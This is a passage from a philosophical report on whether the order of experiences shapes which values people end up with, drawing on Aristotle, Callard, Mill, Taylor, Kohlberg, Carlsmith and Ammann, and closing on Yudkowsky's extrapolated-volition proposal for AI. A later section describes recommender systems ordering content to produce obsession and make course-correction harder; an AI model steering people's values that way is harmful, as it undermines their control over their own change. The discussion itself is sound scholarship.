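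The preparation is practice. Aristotle thinks that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre. He raises the objection that a person who does just acts must already be just. He answers that someone can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because another person told them what to write. Similarly, a girl can divide a cake fairly because her father tells her how. She will be just only when she knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake, and does it from a settled character.

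It is less clear how doing as she is told could get her there. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good*, offers an explanation based on Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because". The girl has "the that" when she knows that it is just to give her brother an equal slice. She has "the because" when she also understands why. At first, her belief that sharing is just may be like her belief that Paris is the capital of France. By sharing, with some guidance, she can come to enjoy it for what it is and not as a way to earn praise. Burnyeat argues that learning to enjoy just acts in this way is the same as learning that they are worth doing for their own sake. This is why Aristotle treats pleasure as a sign of character, so that a man who turns down a third drink but resents doing so is not yet temperate.

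The lectures then supply "the because". Burnyeat describes Aristotle's audience as people who already want to act well and need to understand this part of their lives more deeply. Someone who has never cared about being fair could understand a lecture on why fairness matters, and pass an exam on it, without caring any more than before.

This is a good reason for values to depend on order, and it doesn't require students to obey their parents forever. Burnyeat says that understanding "the because" also corrects and completes a person's grasp of "the that". Suppose a boy learned to share only with his relatives. That upbringing gives him a starting point for understanding what is good about sharing. Once he understands this, he may see that it applies to strangers too, and so correct what he was taught.

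### Acting for the sake of a value not yet felt

The girl with the cake relies on her father to choose what she will learn to care about. Adults sometimes try to acquire a new value by themselves, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) follows Samuel Scheffler in holding that valuing something involves more than believing it is good. A person who values opera also has feelings about it, sees it as giving them reasons to act, and considers these responses warranted. Many people believe that opera is valuable but would make no effort to hear one.

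One of Callard's examples is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed, and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relieve stress or impress anybody, and it takes time and money away from things he already cares about. He could say he is doing it because music is valuable in itself, but Callard thinks this would sound unconvincing because he does not yet appreciate that value.

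Callard contrasts Bill with her own decision to give up vegetarianism. When she visited relatives in Hungary, they kept serving her meat, and she valued being a good guest, so she started eating it and even tried to enjoy it. She calls this self-cultivation because a value she already had guided the change, whereas Bill has no existing value that would guide him to love music.

The value of music would be the right reason for the student to take the class, but he doesn't see that value yet, so it is unclear what reason he acts on. In an interview excerpted in *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (Leiter Reports, 2018), Callard answers that people can act on what she calls proleptic reasons. A person who acts on such a reason knows that it isn't quite the right one and treats it as standing in for a better reason they hope to grasp later.

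Suppose Bill first buys a concert ticket because a friend falls silent during slow movements, and he suspects he is missing something. A few months later he notices a melody returning in a different key, and he buys another ticket to hear that happen again. Each reason is better than the last, and he regards each as provisional. He also wants more than to please his friend. If that were all he wanted, he would stop going to concerts once he had learned to fake appreciation perfectly, but in fact he would feel that he had failed.

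The later value is supposed to justify the earlier steps because it was what Bill was after all along. Callard says that a purpose can guide people as they get better at grasping it. On the much more plausible reading of this, buying the first ticket was reasonable at the time because his friend's silence was some evidence that there was something worth hearing. What Bill learns later confirms this and lets him say what he was looking for. This reading requires music to have been worth loving before Bill loved it. On the other reading, his eventual love of music makes it true, looking back, that buying the ticket was reasonable. This can't be right, since buying it would then have been unreasonable if he had died the following week, and Carlsmith's victim of brainwashing could justify the brainwashing in the same way.

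On Callard's account, the choice is also less daunting than the ones Paul describes, in which a person must decide in advance whether to be transformed. Bill can leave at the interval, and he repeatedly decides whether to continue, knowing slightly more about music each time.

Order matters a good deal in aspiration. Callard went to university to study physics and changed to classics. She writes that she would not have majored in classics at a university without a physics department, because she came to classics through physics. She later left a doctoral programme in classics for one in philosophy. With a different first course, she might have come to care about other things. This dependence on order doesn't seem irrational, as long as each subject was worth caring about and she came to care about it by learning what was good in it.

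But those conditions are demanding, and Callard doesn't try to show how to tell whether a change meets them. She says she is assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better. A recruit to a violent movement may also begin with a vague sense that he has something yet to understand, look for mentors, and work hard for years, so we need some way to tell growth from mere change.

### Asking those who know both

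John Stuart Mill offers one test in *Utilitarianism* (1998, first published in 1861). He argues that one pleasure is higher in quality than another if all or almost all people who know both clearly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. Applying this test to Bill means finding out whether people who know life with and without classical music prefer life with it.

Suppose 100 people take Bill's class. Forty drop out in the first month, and sixty go on to love the music. Of those sixty, 54 would not want to return to their old lives, while the other six miss being able to enjoy whatever was on the radio. If only the sixty count as knowing both lives, 90% of the judges prefer life with the music. If the dropouts count too, and none of them prefers it, the figure is 54%. Mill would say the dropouts never really knew the music. He may be right, but if people have to enjoy the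 music to count as knowing it, the judges will almost always favour it.

The reverse change raises the same problem. Clara, a hypothetical banker, loved string quartets at twenty. She then took a demanding job among people who had no interest in music, and at 45 she finds quartets dull and would rather play golf. She has known both lives and prefers the one without quartets. Mill writes that the capacity for nobler feelings is "in most natures a very tender plant, easily killed", and that it can die because a person's work and company give them no chance to use it. If this happened to Clara, she is no longer a competent judge.

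Clara's new preference for golf can't be our only evidence that she has lost something, or this becomes an excuse for ignoring every judge who disagrees. We could ask her what she hears. If she can no longer follow the interplay of the four instruments, she has lost an ability. But if she still hears everything a good critic hears and is bored by it, she is a competent judge who disagrees with Mill. Bill can probably hear more than he used to and can still enjoy his old records, so the two changes may well differ in the way Mill's argument requires.

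Even then, the test works better for music than for morality. An interrogator who tortures prisoners may learn to notice signs of pain that other people miss, and may come to prefer this work to his old office job. He has gained an ability, but this doesn't show that his values have improved. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguishes goals that matter only because we happen to want them, such as an ice cream after lunch, from goals that seem to make a claim on us. Nothing is wrong if someone stops wanting the ice cream, but we think someone who stops caring about other people's pain has become callous. Taylor argues that a mere preference, even a competent judge's, can't show that a goal is of this second kind.

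### Asking whether the change removed an error

Taylor's own proposal is to judge the change itself. He thinks that we can sometimes show that moving from one view to another is a gain, and that moving back would not be, even when the two sides share no standard for settling their dispute. People often assume that they need such a standard, and they despair of moral argument when they can't find one. Showing that one view is better than another doesn't establish that it is the final truth, since a third view might be better than either.

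He describes three ways to show this, and takes the first two from the history of science. First, the new view may explain why the old one kept running into trouble. Followers of Aristotle's physics believed that nothing moves unless something moves it, so they looked in vain for whatever kept pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon. Galileo's successors could explain both the flight and the failed search, because on their view continued motion needs no pusher. Second, the new view may succeed in a way that the old one can't account for. Scholars who sought to understand their place in a meaningful cosmos could say that they never aimed to control nature, but their view implied that nobody would ever control it very much, and they had no good explanation when people did.

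Taylor suggests that our attitude to cruel punishments changed in a similar way. In the mid-eighteenth century, crowds in Paris could watch the authorities torture a man to death. On Taylor's account, these people thought that pain mattered, but they also thought that a terrible crime disturbed the order of the world and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. Once people had good reason to give up this picture of the world, such punishments were still painful but had lost their main justification. Taylor acknowledges that the change also had other causes, some perhaps less creditable.

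In the third kind of case, we can see directly that the change removes a mistake. Taylor's example is Pete, who screams at his parents, is arrogant towards his younger siblings, and constantly feels cheated. He has been assuming, without quite saying it to himself, that the eldest child is owed more than the others. When he puts this into words, he finds that he doesn't believe it. His behaviour improves, and he is confident that he has grown, because he couldn't keep the old attitude once he noticed what it was.

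Suppose that at 25 Pete slips back into resenting his siblings for getting as much as he does. He can't defend this change as he defended the first, because he hasn't found a confusion in the idea that siblings deserve equal treatment. To hold his old attitude again, he would have to stop noticing what it assumes. Now suppose instead that he decides he has been doing too much for his family and starts keeping his weekends for himself. This may look like the old selfishness. But if he had been confusing fairness with never asking for anything, he has corrected another mistake, and Taylor can count this change as growth too, because what matters is how Pete came to make it.

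The test seems right for Pete, but it also suggests that the order of his experiences matters less than it first appeared. He could have found his mistake about eldest children at fifteen or at thirty, after almost any conversation that made him state it. When growth means correcting a real error, different sequences of experiences should tend to lead to the same view, though some may take much longer.

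### Does moral judgment develop in a fixed order?

If people's moral views usually changed in one direction and almost never changed back, this would be some evidence of the asymmetry Taylor describes. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops this way, through six stages. At Stage 1, people reason about avoiding punishment, and at Stage 2 about what they can get in exchange. At Stage 3 they appeal to being a good person in the eyes of family and friends, and at Stage 4 to law and social order. At Stage 5 they reason about rights and fair agreements, and at Stage 6 about universal principles.

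The main evidence came from a study that Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published in 1983. They interviewed 58 American boys, aged 10, 13 or 16 at the start, every three or four years for up to twenty years. The interviewers asked about dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored the reasons each boy gave rather than whether he was for or against the theft. No boy skipped a stage between interviews. In about one comparison in twenty, a boy scored lower than he had the time before, which the researchers attributed to measurement error. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph based on these data, shows Stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence, Stage 3 rising and then falling, and Stage 4 increasing throughout. Stage 5 also increased but remained rare.

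Supporters drew strong conclusions from this and later work. According to *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, data from more than thirty societies show that people everywhere go through the stages in the same order, though they stop at different points, and never move down unless they are mentally ill or lose mental capacity. Critics noted that Kohlberg had revised his scoring after an earlier version seemed to show some students going backwards, so the order may be partly a product of the scoring. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that a theory built on interviews with boys might undervalue reasoning about care and relationships, although later reviews found that men and women score similarly.

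Other researchers looked for the same order with the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire on which people rate the importance of ready-made considerations to a dilemma. Davison, Robbins and Swanson (1978), in *Stage structure in objective moral judgments*, found a pattern that mostly fitted Kohlberg's theory. Scores for neighbouring stages were more closely related than scores for distant ones, and older people tended to favour later stages. The main exception was that some people gave more weight to Stage 2 reasons than the theory predicted. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, repeated the procedure with 234 people in three age groups of 78, including a more representative group of adults, and found no clear evidence of a specific order. Both studies compared people of different ages, so neither could show how any one person changes. Overall, the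 evidence suggests that people's reasons tend to shift from punishment and self-interest towards relationships and then social rules as they grow up, but it gives much less support for six distinct steps, or for the highest ones.

Even if everyone passed through Kohlberg's stages in the same order, we would learn little about order-dependent value change. The stages are results, whereas commutativity concerns the order of the experiences and arguments that produce them. If boys with very different childhoods all passed through the same stages, that would suggest the order of their experiences made little difference to how their reasoning developed. The stages also leave most of a person's values open. Two soldiers on opposite sides of a war can both be at Stage 4, each loyal to the laws of his own country. And a fixed sequence need not be an improvement, since eyesight changes predictably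 with age but gets worse.

### The same story from the other side

The most serious problem for the case from upbringing is that indoctrination also works best when it comes first. Aristotle says the same kind of practice produces both good and bad lyre-players, and both just and unjust people. *Becoming Bad*, a study of his account of vice, argues that bad people also acquire their character through habit, and that their reason then endorses what they do. Rationalizing their bad habits sustains those habits and hides from these people what they ought to aim at.

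Suppose a boy named Niko grows up in a criminal gang. His uncle takes him along to collect debts. At first the beatings make him sick, but after a year he is proud of his nerve, and later his uncle explains the code of loyalty behind them. Niko's education has now followed every step that Burnyeat describes. He has a "that" and a "because", he enjoys the work for its own sake, and he will say he found out for himself that what his uncle told him was true. At thirty, he hears an argument for human rights, and it sounds to him like talk for people who have never had to protect anyone.

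Aristotle can answer that the difference lies in what Niko learned. Beating debtors is not noble, so Niko never had "the that", only a false belief that he enjoyed acting on. This is surely correct, but Niko would say the same about people who refuse to fight for their families. Aristotle says that a good person judges such things rightly, just as a healthy person correctly tastes what is sweet or bitter. Doctors can usually discover that someone is ill without asking how their food tastes, but it is much harder to examine a person's character without relying on any view about what is good.

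Upbringings also differ in how they treat what might count against them. The father who teaches his daughter to share asks her to notice how her brother feels when he gets the smaller slice. Niko's uncle has to teach him not to think about the debtor's children. Callard draws a similar line in education. She accepts that adults must decide what young children will learn to value, but thinks it disrespectful to keep doing so once they reach university. Her best teacher would stare intently at her while she spoke and then often reply only, "Another sentence", which forced her to find out what she thought. An upbringing that prepares people to question it differs from one that prepares them to dismiss questions, but the difference is one of degree, since good parents also keep their children away from some influences and hope that some arguments will never tempt them.

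Converts are a problem for Taylor's test. Suppose Marta leaves a strict religious community, saying she had mistaken fear for reverence, and Daniel joins it, saying he had mistaken loneliness for freedom. Each claims to have cleared up a confusion, and each can explain why the other went wrong. Taylor might reply that it matters whether the confusion was real. Pete's was, because he disowned the assumption as soon as he stated it. But Marta may really have been afraid, and Daniel may really have been lonely. In that case, both learned something true about themselves and changed their lives as if it showed whether the community's beliefs are correct, but neither discovery shows that.

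Taylor also compares moral insight to taking a second look. Someone who thinks they see a pink elephant in a classroom rubs their eyes, looks carefully, and trusts the second look more than the first. This is reasonable partly because people have checked careful looking against touch, photographs and other witnesses many times. Converts have a strong sense of seeing more clearly, but they have had few chances to check how often that sense is right.

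Mill's test has a similar weakness, because the experiences that qualify the judges also shape their preferences. Suppose that one critic grew up with Indian ragas and learned to love symphonies at thirty, and another did the reverse. Both know both kinds of music well, but each may still prefer the one they loved first. Excluding judges whose tastes depend on their history would leave none, since everyone who knows music heard it in some order. Mill's test is therefore most useful where judges with different histories agree. It probably shows that deep friendship is better than none, but it is much less useful for ranking ragas against symphonies, or Marta's life against Daniel's.

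### Which differences can be repaired

Learning to love music is almost entirely a matter of prerequisites, like the courses on Persian poetry. A late Beethoven quartet may bore Bill if he hears it before the class, but he can hear it again afterwards. Clara could probably recover much of what she lost by going to concerts again. Convergence allows for lifelong differences, because nobody has time to learn to love everything. Callard might have remained a physicist, but loving classics does not make someone dismiss physics, so a person with unlimited time could come to value both.

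The same is true of Aristotle's advice about lectures. A student who hears them too early can return when their character is ready. But children's characters keep forming while they wait. A boy who gets no training in fairness still deals with other people every day, and Aristotle thinks that he will become just or unjust by doing so. By the time someone tries to teach him, he may have habits that make him laugh at the lesson, in which case the missing prerequisite has turned into lock-in.

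Aristotle is unclear about how permanent this is. He says that an unjust man cannot become just merely by wishing to. He compares him to a man who has made himself ill by ignoring his doctors, and who might still recover with treatment, but also to someone who has thrown a stone and cannot take it back. In Book 10 he says that it is hard, if not impossible, to remove long-standing traits by argument, but he also wants laws that keep adults practising good habits. His view may be that argument cannot change a bad character but practice sometimes can. If so, Niko might learn more from working for a year beside the people he used to threaten than from any number of seminars.

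Taylor is more hopeful about argument. He observes that people who commit atrocities seldom flatly reject the rule against killing. They claim that their victims are not fully human, are dangerous, or have done something terrible, and evidence can often show that such claims are false. Niko too may believe that debtors who don't pay are cheats who could easily find the money. If he learns that most of them could not, he has a reason to change that he can recognise by his present standard. But Taylor admits that reasoning may not resolve disagreements between people whose starting points are far enough apart, and Niko may be able to avoid the evidence for the rest of his life.

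Good character also involves some lock-in. Aristotle requires a just person to act from "a firm and unchangeable character", and most of us would think less of someone whom a clever speaker could talk into cruelty. Suppose Niko would have become a gentle man, who despised his uncle's code and refused to join in the beatings, if his parents had kept him away from his uncle until he grew up. The gentle Niko and the violent Niko might then meet all the same influences and never come to share the same values. Someone who believes that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it can say that only the violent Niko is mistaken, and that the gentle one is right not to change. But if a person's fully considered attitudes determine what is good, we need another way to choose between the two, and neither Aristotle nor Callard offers one.

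Parents have to raise their children without waiting for philosophers to settle this question, but they can avoid some kinds of lock-in. A father can have his daughter share her cake, and can explain why, without teaching her that anyone who questions sharing is wicked or stupid. If he turns out to be wrong about something, she will be able to listen to the person who tells her so.

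## A persuasive novel and a bliss machine

A person who has learned to hear people out may also be more open to books that she would do better to avoid. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. Suppose that Ruth, a hypothetical nurse who cares a great deal about strangers, learns that the novel would make her an egoist too. This sounds like brainwashing to her now, but after reading the novel she would say that it had shown her a better way to live.

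Carlsmith's other example is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to regard that time as the highest good, because the machine rewards their brains so strongly. The reward is the same kind that people get from travel, good food or romantic love. Ruth cares about many things besides pleasure, but she knows that after using the machine she would rank it above all of them. Perhaps she would then have an addiction that she approved of, or perhaps she doesn't yet know how good the experience is, like someone who has never been in love.

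Unlike Paul's prospective parents, who cannot tell how they will change, Ruth can predict exactly how the novel and the bliss machine would each change her. But as Carlsmith points out, her predictions don't settle whether either change would be a mistake.

### Which judgment comes last

Ruth objects to the novel before reading it and approves of it afterwards. She knows what the book is like only after reading it, but that doesn't settle which judgment to trust. Suppose a second novel turns egoists into altruists just as reliably, and each book works every time she reads it. If she reads the egoist novel and then the second one, she ends up an altruist who thinks the first book corrupted her and the second corrected her. Reversing the order leaves her an egoist who thinks the opposite. She knows both books either way, and rereading them would only switch her back and forth.

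With the machine, the first influence may be the one that lasts instead. Someone who ranks time in the machine above everything else has little reason to leave it for a novel, and if she does read one, the hero's triumphs will seem dull by comparison. But if she reads the egoist novel first, and its hero despises comfort, she may try the machine once and decide it is for weaklings. In both cases, the order of the influences determines which judgment Ruth ends up with, but gives her no reason to think that judgment is correct.

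### Would it have worked with any content?

One of several ways Carlsmith discusses to tell insight from manipulation is to ask whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. If a fiery speaker persuades an audience that taxes are too high, but could just as easily have persuaded them that taxes are too low, the speech's success is little evidence about taxes. The same is true of a pattern of pixels that could make people believe anything.

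The novel passes this test because it persuades readers only through its ideas about egoism. Many harmless attachments at least partly fail it. People who love their hometown or family would probably have loved a different one if they had grown up in it. Carlsmith adds that if there is no independent truth about value, we can't object that such influences fail to track it.

The test is hard to apply to the machine. If the same reward had accompanied counting buttons, users would presumably have come to value that, which suggests that the content makes no difference. But a user could reply that the bliss is the content and the buttons would have been incidental.

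The test is more useful against general claims than against attachments. A man who loves his hometown doesn't usually conclude that everyone should live there, so it hardly matters that another town would have suited him as well. The speaker's audience does draw a general conclusion, without a good reason. Egoism is also a general claim, but the novel still passes the test.

### Does the earlier self approve?

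Ruth could refuse any change she objects to beforehand. This would protect her from the novel and the machine, but the same policy would also protect bad values. Niko, the young man from the criminal gang, might refuse to spend a year beside the people he used to threaten because he knows it would make him gentler. Children also object to many things that do them good. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) gives the example of piano lessons, which a child may dread but remember fondly as an adult.

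Approval beforehand doesn't show that a change is an improvement either. Carlsmith imagines a person who cheerfully agrees to look at some whirling pixels that will take over their mind. This person might not know what they're agreeing to. But suppose Ruth's brother is tired of visiting their sick mother, and chooses the novel because it will stop him feeling guilty. He knows exactly what the novel will do, but it still seems wrong to say that it gives him an insight.

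### Does the later self approve?

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of staying in to work on a paper instead of going to a film. The prediction that she will be glad tomorrow seems a good reason to stay in. But she would also be glad to have taken a drug that warped her perceptions, led her to make terrible choices and kept her happy with them. To exclude such cases, she considers only gladness that will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.

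The reasoning can still go wrong. Like Pettigrew's Deborah, a fourteen-year-old girl who conceives now will reasonably be glad of her child, but she should still wait. She will probably be glad if she waits, too, but Harman denies that this makes either choice fine, because having a child at fourteen would make the girl's life much harder. Harman holds that a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now, because what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, and as a mother the girl would love a particular child whom she doesn't love yet.

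Harman extends the point to changes of character. Someone who likes to challenge authority and doesn't mind being lazy considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Service would make them tougher and more obedient, and they would come to value both traits. Harman thinks this prediction is not a good argument for joining.

Approval after the fact is even less convincing as a justification when one person changes another. Howard retells a story about an old clown who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The clown's gratitude doesn't make what his father did permissible. Howard also discusses a case from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another. The psychiatrist says the treatment is justified because the patient will be glad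 of it. But the treatment itself will cause her gladness. That explains why she will be glad, but it doesn't justify treating her.

Howard thinks that Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. All values have causes, and the patient might come to hold hers for reasons she can defend independently, as the adult pianist can. Howard proposes that we compare the attitudes a person would have in every relevant possible future, not only the one we are planning. The clown's father seems to have considered only the future in which he broke his son's legs. A son with healthy legs would presumably have been glad of them too. This is a better test, but it doesn't help Ruth, because she will be glad of her choice whether or not she reads the novel. Bykvist's philosopher is in the same position when choosing between Oxford and Sweden.

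Carlsmith explains why this kind of approval is so easy to get. If a process gives a person new values and they then ask whether it was a good process, they will probably say yes, because it led them to pursue what they now think is worth pursuing. This holds for a very wide range of processes and values, so we would learn almost nothing from Ruth's approval of the novel beyond the fact that her values had changed.

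Disapproval is more informative than approval because it is less predictable. A person can value compassion and still condemn the cruelty through which they learned it, and Bykvist's married person regrets having married. If most readers of the novel became egoists and wished they had never opened it, Ruth would have a strong reason not to read it.

### Do the person's wishes about how to change approve?

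Ruth also has preferences about how her values change. She might want to change them by reading widely and talking to thoughtful people, and not when she is exhausted after a night shift. Judging a change by these preferences might seem fairer than judging it by either her altruism or the egoism that would replace it.

In one of Carlsmith's cases, Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Most of us would side with the wish. But both are only desires, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should have more authority. In other cases we would side against the wish. When the first beatings made Niko sick, he may well have wished he felt nothing. His uncle's training would then have passed a test that relied on his wishes.

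Ruth's wishes about how to change may also allow the novel. If she believes in reading any honest and well-argued book, she should read this one. But she can treat that conclusion as a reason to doubt her rule. Carlsmith thinks people do reason this way. Someone who learns that their favourite method of moral reflection would make them abandon a cherished value can start to question the method. This is sensible, but it means that Ruth's wishes about how to change don't settle the matter, because she is using her other values to judge them. If we forbid her to revise these wishes, we treat them as infallible. We would then have to accept the wishes of people who want to fix their beliefs early and never learn anything that might disturb them.

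### The circle

We could try to solve this by asking how Ruth would want to change if she were wiser and better informed. But we would then need to know which process would make her wiser, including whether that process involves reading the novel.

| Procedure for making Ruth wiser | Values it leads to | Procedure she then recommends |
|---|---|---|
| includes the novel | egoism | one that includes the novel |
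| leaves the novel out | altruism | one that leaves the novel out |

Each procedure would be chosen if we used it to choose a procedure, so this test cannot decide between them. Carlsmith compares the problem to defining the best voting procedure as the one that would win a vote held under the best voting procedure. We could use Ruth's present wishes to break the tie, but we have just seen the problem with relying on them.

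Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we define what is valuable for Ruth as whatever ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith asks why we should use ten copies rather than a hundred, or a thousand years rather than a billion. There is always a more thorough procedure, and it might reveal a mistake in the one we chose.

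A reader of the essay suggested moving in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reasonable way to decide whom to trust. It works well for early steps such as getting out of immediate danger, since almost any version of Ruth would think better afterwards. But suppose she reads the novel one chapter a week for forty weeks. Each week she finds it a little more persuasive and willingly approves reading the next chapter, yet by the end she has changed in a way she would have refused at the start.

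Carlsmith concludes that the people we might become are possible advisers, and that we can decide whether to listen to them. On this view, Ruth can know that she would become an egoist after reflecting under supposedly ideal conditions, and still reject that egoist's opinion. This avoids the circle, but she still needs a way to choose among the advisers.

### Having a part in one's own change

*1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) opens the essay series *The Value Change Problem* with the premise that human values are malleable. The series argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann takes "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of political institutions. Likewise, a change of values is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever values it produced. As a first proposal, Ammann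 suggests that this depends mainly on how far the person directed the change and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

The examples all concern jazz. David falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and comes to love jazz. Like Callard's Bill, he could have stopped at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love the music. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks which videos a platform shows, selects one jazz video after another. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed. Ammann considers David's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's ambiguous. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing. Since all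 three end up loving the same music, the difference must lie in how they came to love it.

Order can affect how much control a person has. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, a later essay in the series, Ammann notes that a platform can order its recommendations in a way that makes it harder for people to correct course.

The account handles cults better than it handles Ruth's novel. She can close the book at any page, which counts in the book's favour. But she might also be free to leave the bliss machine at any time, and once she has used it she may never want to. Being able to stop must therefore require more than being free to leave. It can't require still wanting to stop, because David doesn't want to stop listening to jazz either. Perhaps it requires still being able to take objections seriously, which David presumably can do and a machine user who thinks of nothing else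 presumably can't. But the egoist Ruth might listen to objections as patiently as she did before and find them unconvincing.

Readers of the series raised other difficulties. One pointed out that whenever people join a new social group, they take on new values, at first like a mask and later sincerely, and that this is usually fine. The same reader mentioned antidepressants, which can change what people value by acting directly on the brain. If the patient's consent makes this legitimate, we still have to decide what to say about a patient who consents and unexpectedly develops schizophrenia. Requiring people to know the effects in advance does not solve everything either. Suppose a pill makes people 1% more like a mass murderer and earns them a million dollars. Someone might take it freely and knowingly, and then be slightly more willing to take the next one.

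Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might have good reason to accept a change they cannot interrupt, and becoming a parent seems to be such a change. The reader suggested that such a change is acceptable if the person endorses it now and would still endorse it after learning more and reflecting. Ammann saw the appeal of this but replied that reflection might lead to several different selves, and we don't know what those selves would accept. Ammann prefers to insist on legitimacy even when doing so has drawbacks. By this standard, it would be wrong to press a button that magically made everyone peaceful, at least if people had no say in it.

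The most serious objection is that someone else may have shaped the self that directs the change. One reader observed that powerful people have often spread values such as aggressive patriotism or an excessive concern with professional success for their own ends. Ammann agreed, and added that our history has already influenced us when we judge which changes are legitimate. At thirty, Niko makes his own decisions and can change course whenever he likes, but he decides using values he learned from his uncle.

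In a comment on *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, a reader who works on recommender systems proposed a different standard, which judges an AI system's effect on a person by the values that person would have had without it. If we apply it to books, the novel fails because Ruth would have remained an altruist without it. The standard doesn't rely on the approval of a self that the influence created. But a music teacher who gives Bill a new love of quartets might fail too, and the reader acknowledged that the standard could prevent beneficial changes.

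### When nothing is allowed to change

If Ruth never read anything that might change her values, she would avoid every dangerous book but also miss the ones that might make her wiser. Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change can be a harm in itself. A society that systematically kept people from exploring new values would be authoritarian, even if it never tried to persuade anyone. Ammann draws partly on Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should therefore leave themselves room to change their minds.

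People can also lose this room by accident. Ammann uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. Suppose a student cares about learning, and her university measures learning by grades. Her values guide what she notices, so she starts paying more attention to whatever raises her grades. Grades don't measure curiosity or wisdom very well, and she gradually stops looking for these in herself and in other people. She is then less likely to notice that the grades leave anything out. She has stopped noticing the experiences that might have persuaded her that curiosity matters. This can look like a lock-in effect, but it differs because she never heard the case for curiosity and dismissed it.

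Ammann doesn't propose abolishing measures like grades, which are often useful. The danger is that people stop checking whether a measure still captures what they care about. So a person's values can be stable, and can look the same whatever order their experiences come in, because the experiences that would have changed those values no longer affect them.

### Swapping the order as a warning sign

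None of these tests reliably separates insight from manipulation, but changing the order of influences might help. We could give two similar groups of people the same books and experiences in opposite orders, then compare their values. A large difference would show that an early influence had changed how people received a later one, as we would expect if the early influence had taught them to dismiss whatever might have corrected it.

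The table below uses the models from the start of the report to show what this comparison can detect. The first two rows repeat the results for the poetry courses and the lock-in model. The third row replaces the argument for egoism with a much stronger novel, which reduces a reader's compassion to 0.1 whatever it was before, a level at which hospice work no longer has any effect.

| Influences | First order | Reverse order | Difference | Difference after repetition |
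|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language course, poetry course | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hospice work, argument for egoism | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hospice work, irresistible novel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The poetry courses produce a false alarm, since nobody has manipulated the student who takes them in the wrong order. Repeating the courses removes the difference, so it makes sense to let people go back to what they met too early before we draw any conclusion. A difference that remains is more worrying, but it doesn't show that either group has gone wrong, let alone which one. People who worked in the hospice first may dismiss the argument because they understand something that it leaves out. We would still have to look at their reasons, perhaps by asking, as Taylor does, whether the change removed a real confusion.

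The novel in the third row passes the comparison because it is persuasive enough to work in either order. Carlsmith imagines something even stronger, an idea that takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. Since no reordering would reveal such an idea, the comparison is least useful against the strongest manipulation, and a propagandist could pass it by making their propaganda more effective.

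We could detect the influence of the irresistible novel by leaving it out. A person who works in the hospice and never reads it ends up at 0.7 instead of 0.1, so the novel makes a large difference. But so does the poetry course, and so does any education that achieves its purpose. Leaving an influence out shows how powerful it is, and swapping the order shows whether its power depends on what came before, but neither test shows whether it gave people a good reason to change.

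Ruth can still learn from comparisons of this kind. Suppose the novel converts most people who read it at eighteen but hardly any who read it after ten years of nursing. She should then ask the nurses what they think is wrong with it. If they can describe its appeal fairly and point to something it overlooks, she has a reason to distrust it that doesn't depend on her altruism alone. If they refuse to discuss it, their resistance may be only a habit. If the novel converts both groups equally often, she could ask the converts what they used to care about. Those who can still explain why a stranger's pain once mattered to them at least understand what they rejected, but those who can no longer see why it would matter to anyone may have lost an ability, as Clara did if she can no longer follow the four instruments in a quartet.

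## Extrapolated volition as a goal for AI when reflection has several endpoints

Ruth can question the nurses and the converts before she decides whether to open the novel. But someone who builds an AI to act on what Ruth would value after reflection must decide in advance what that reflection includes, and in what order. The best-known proposal for such an AI is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, because the AI's programmers are probably not wise enough to write down the right moral principles.

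### From one man's wish to humanity's

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew what was in it.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. Suppose an AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

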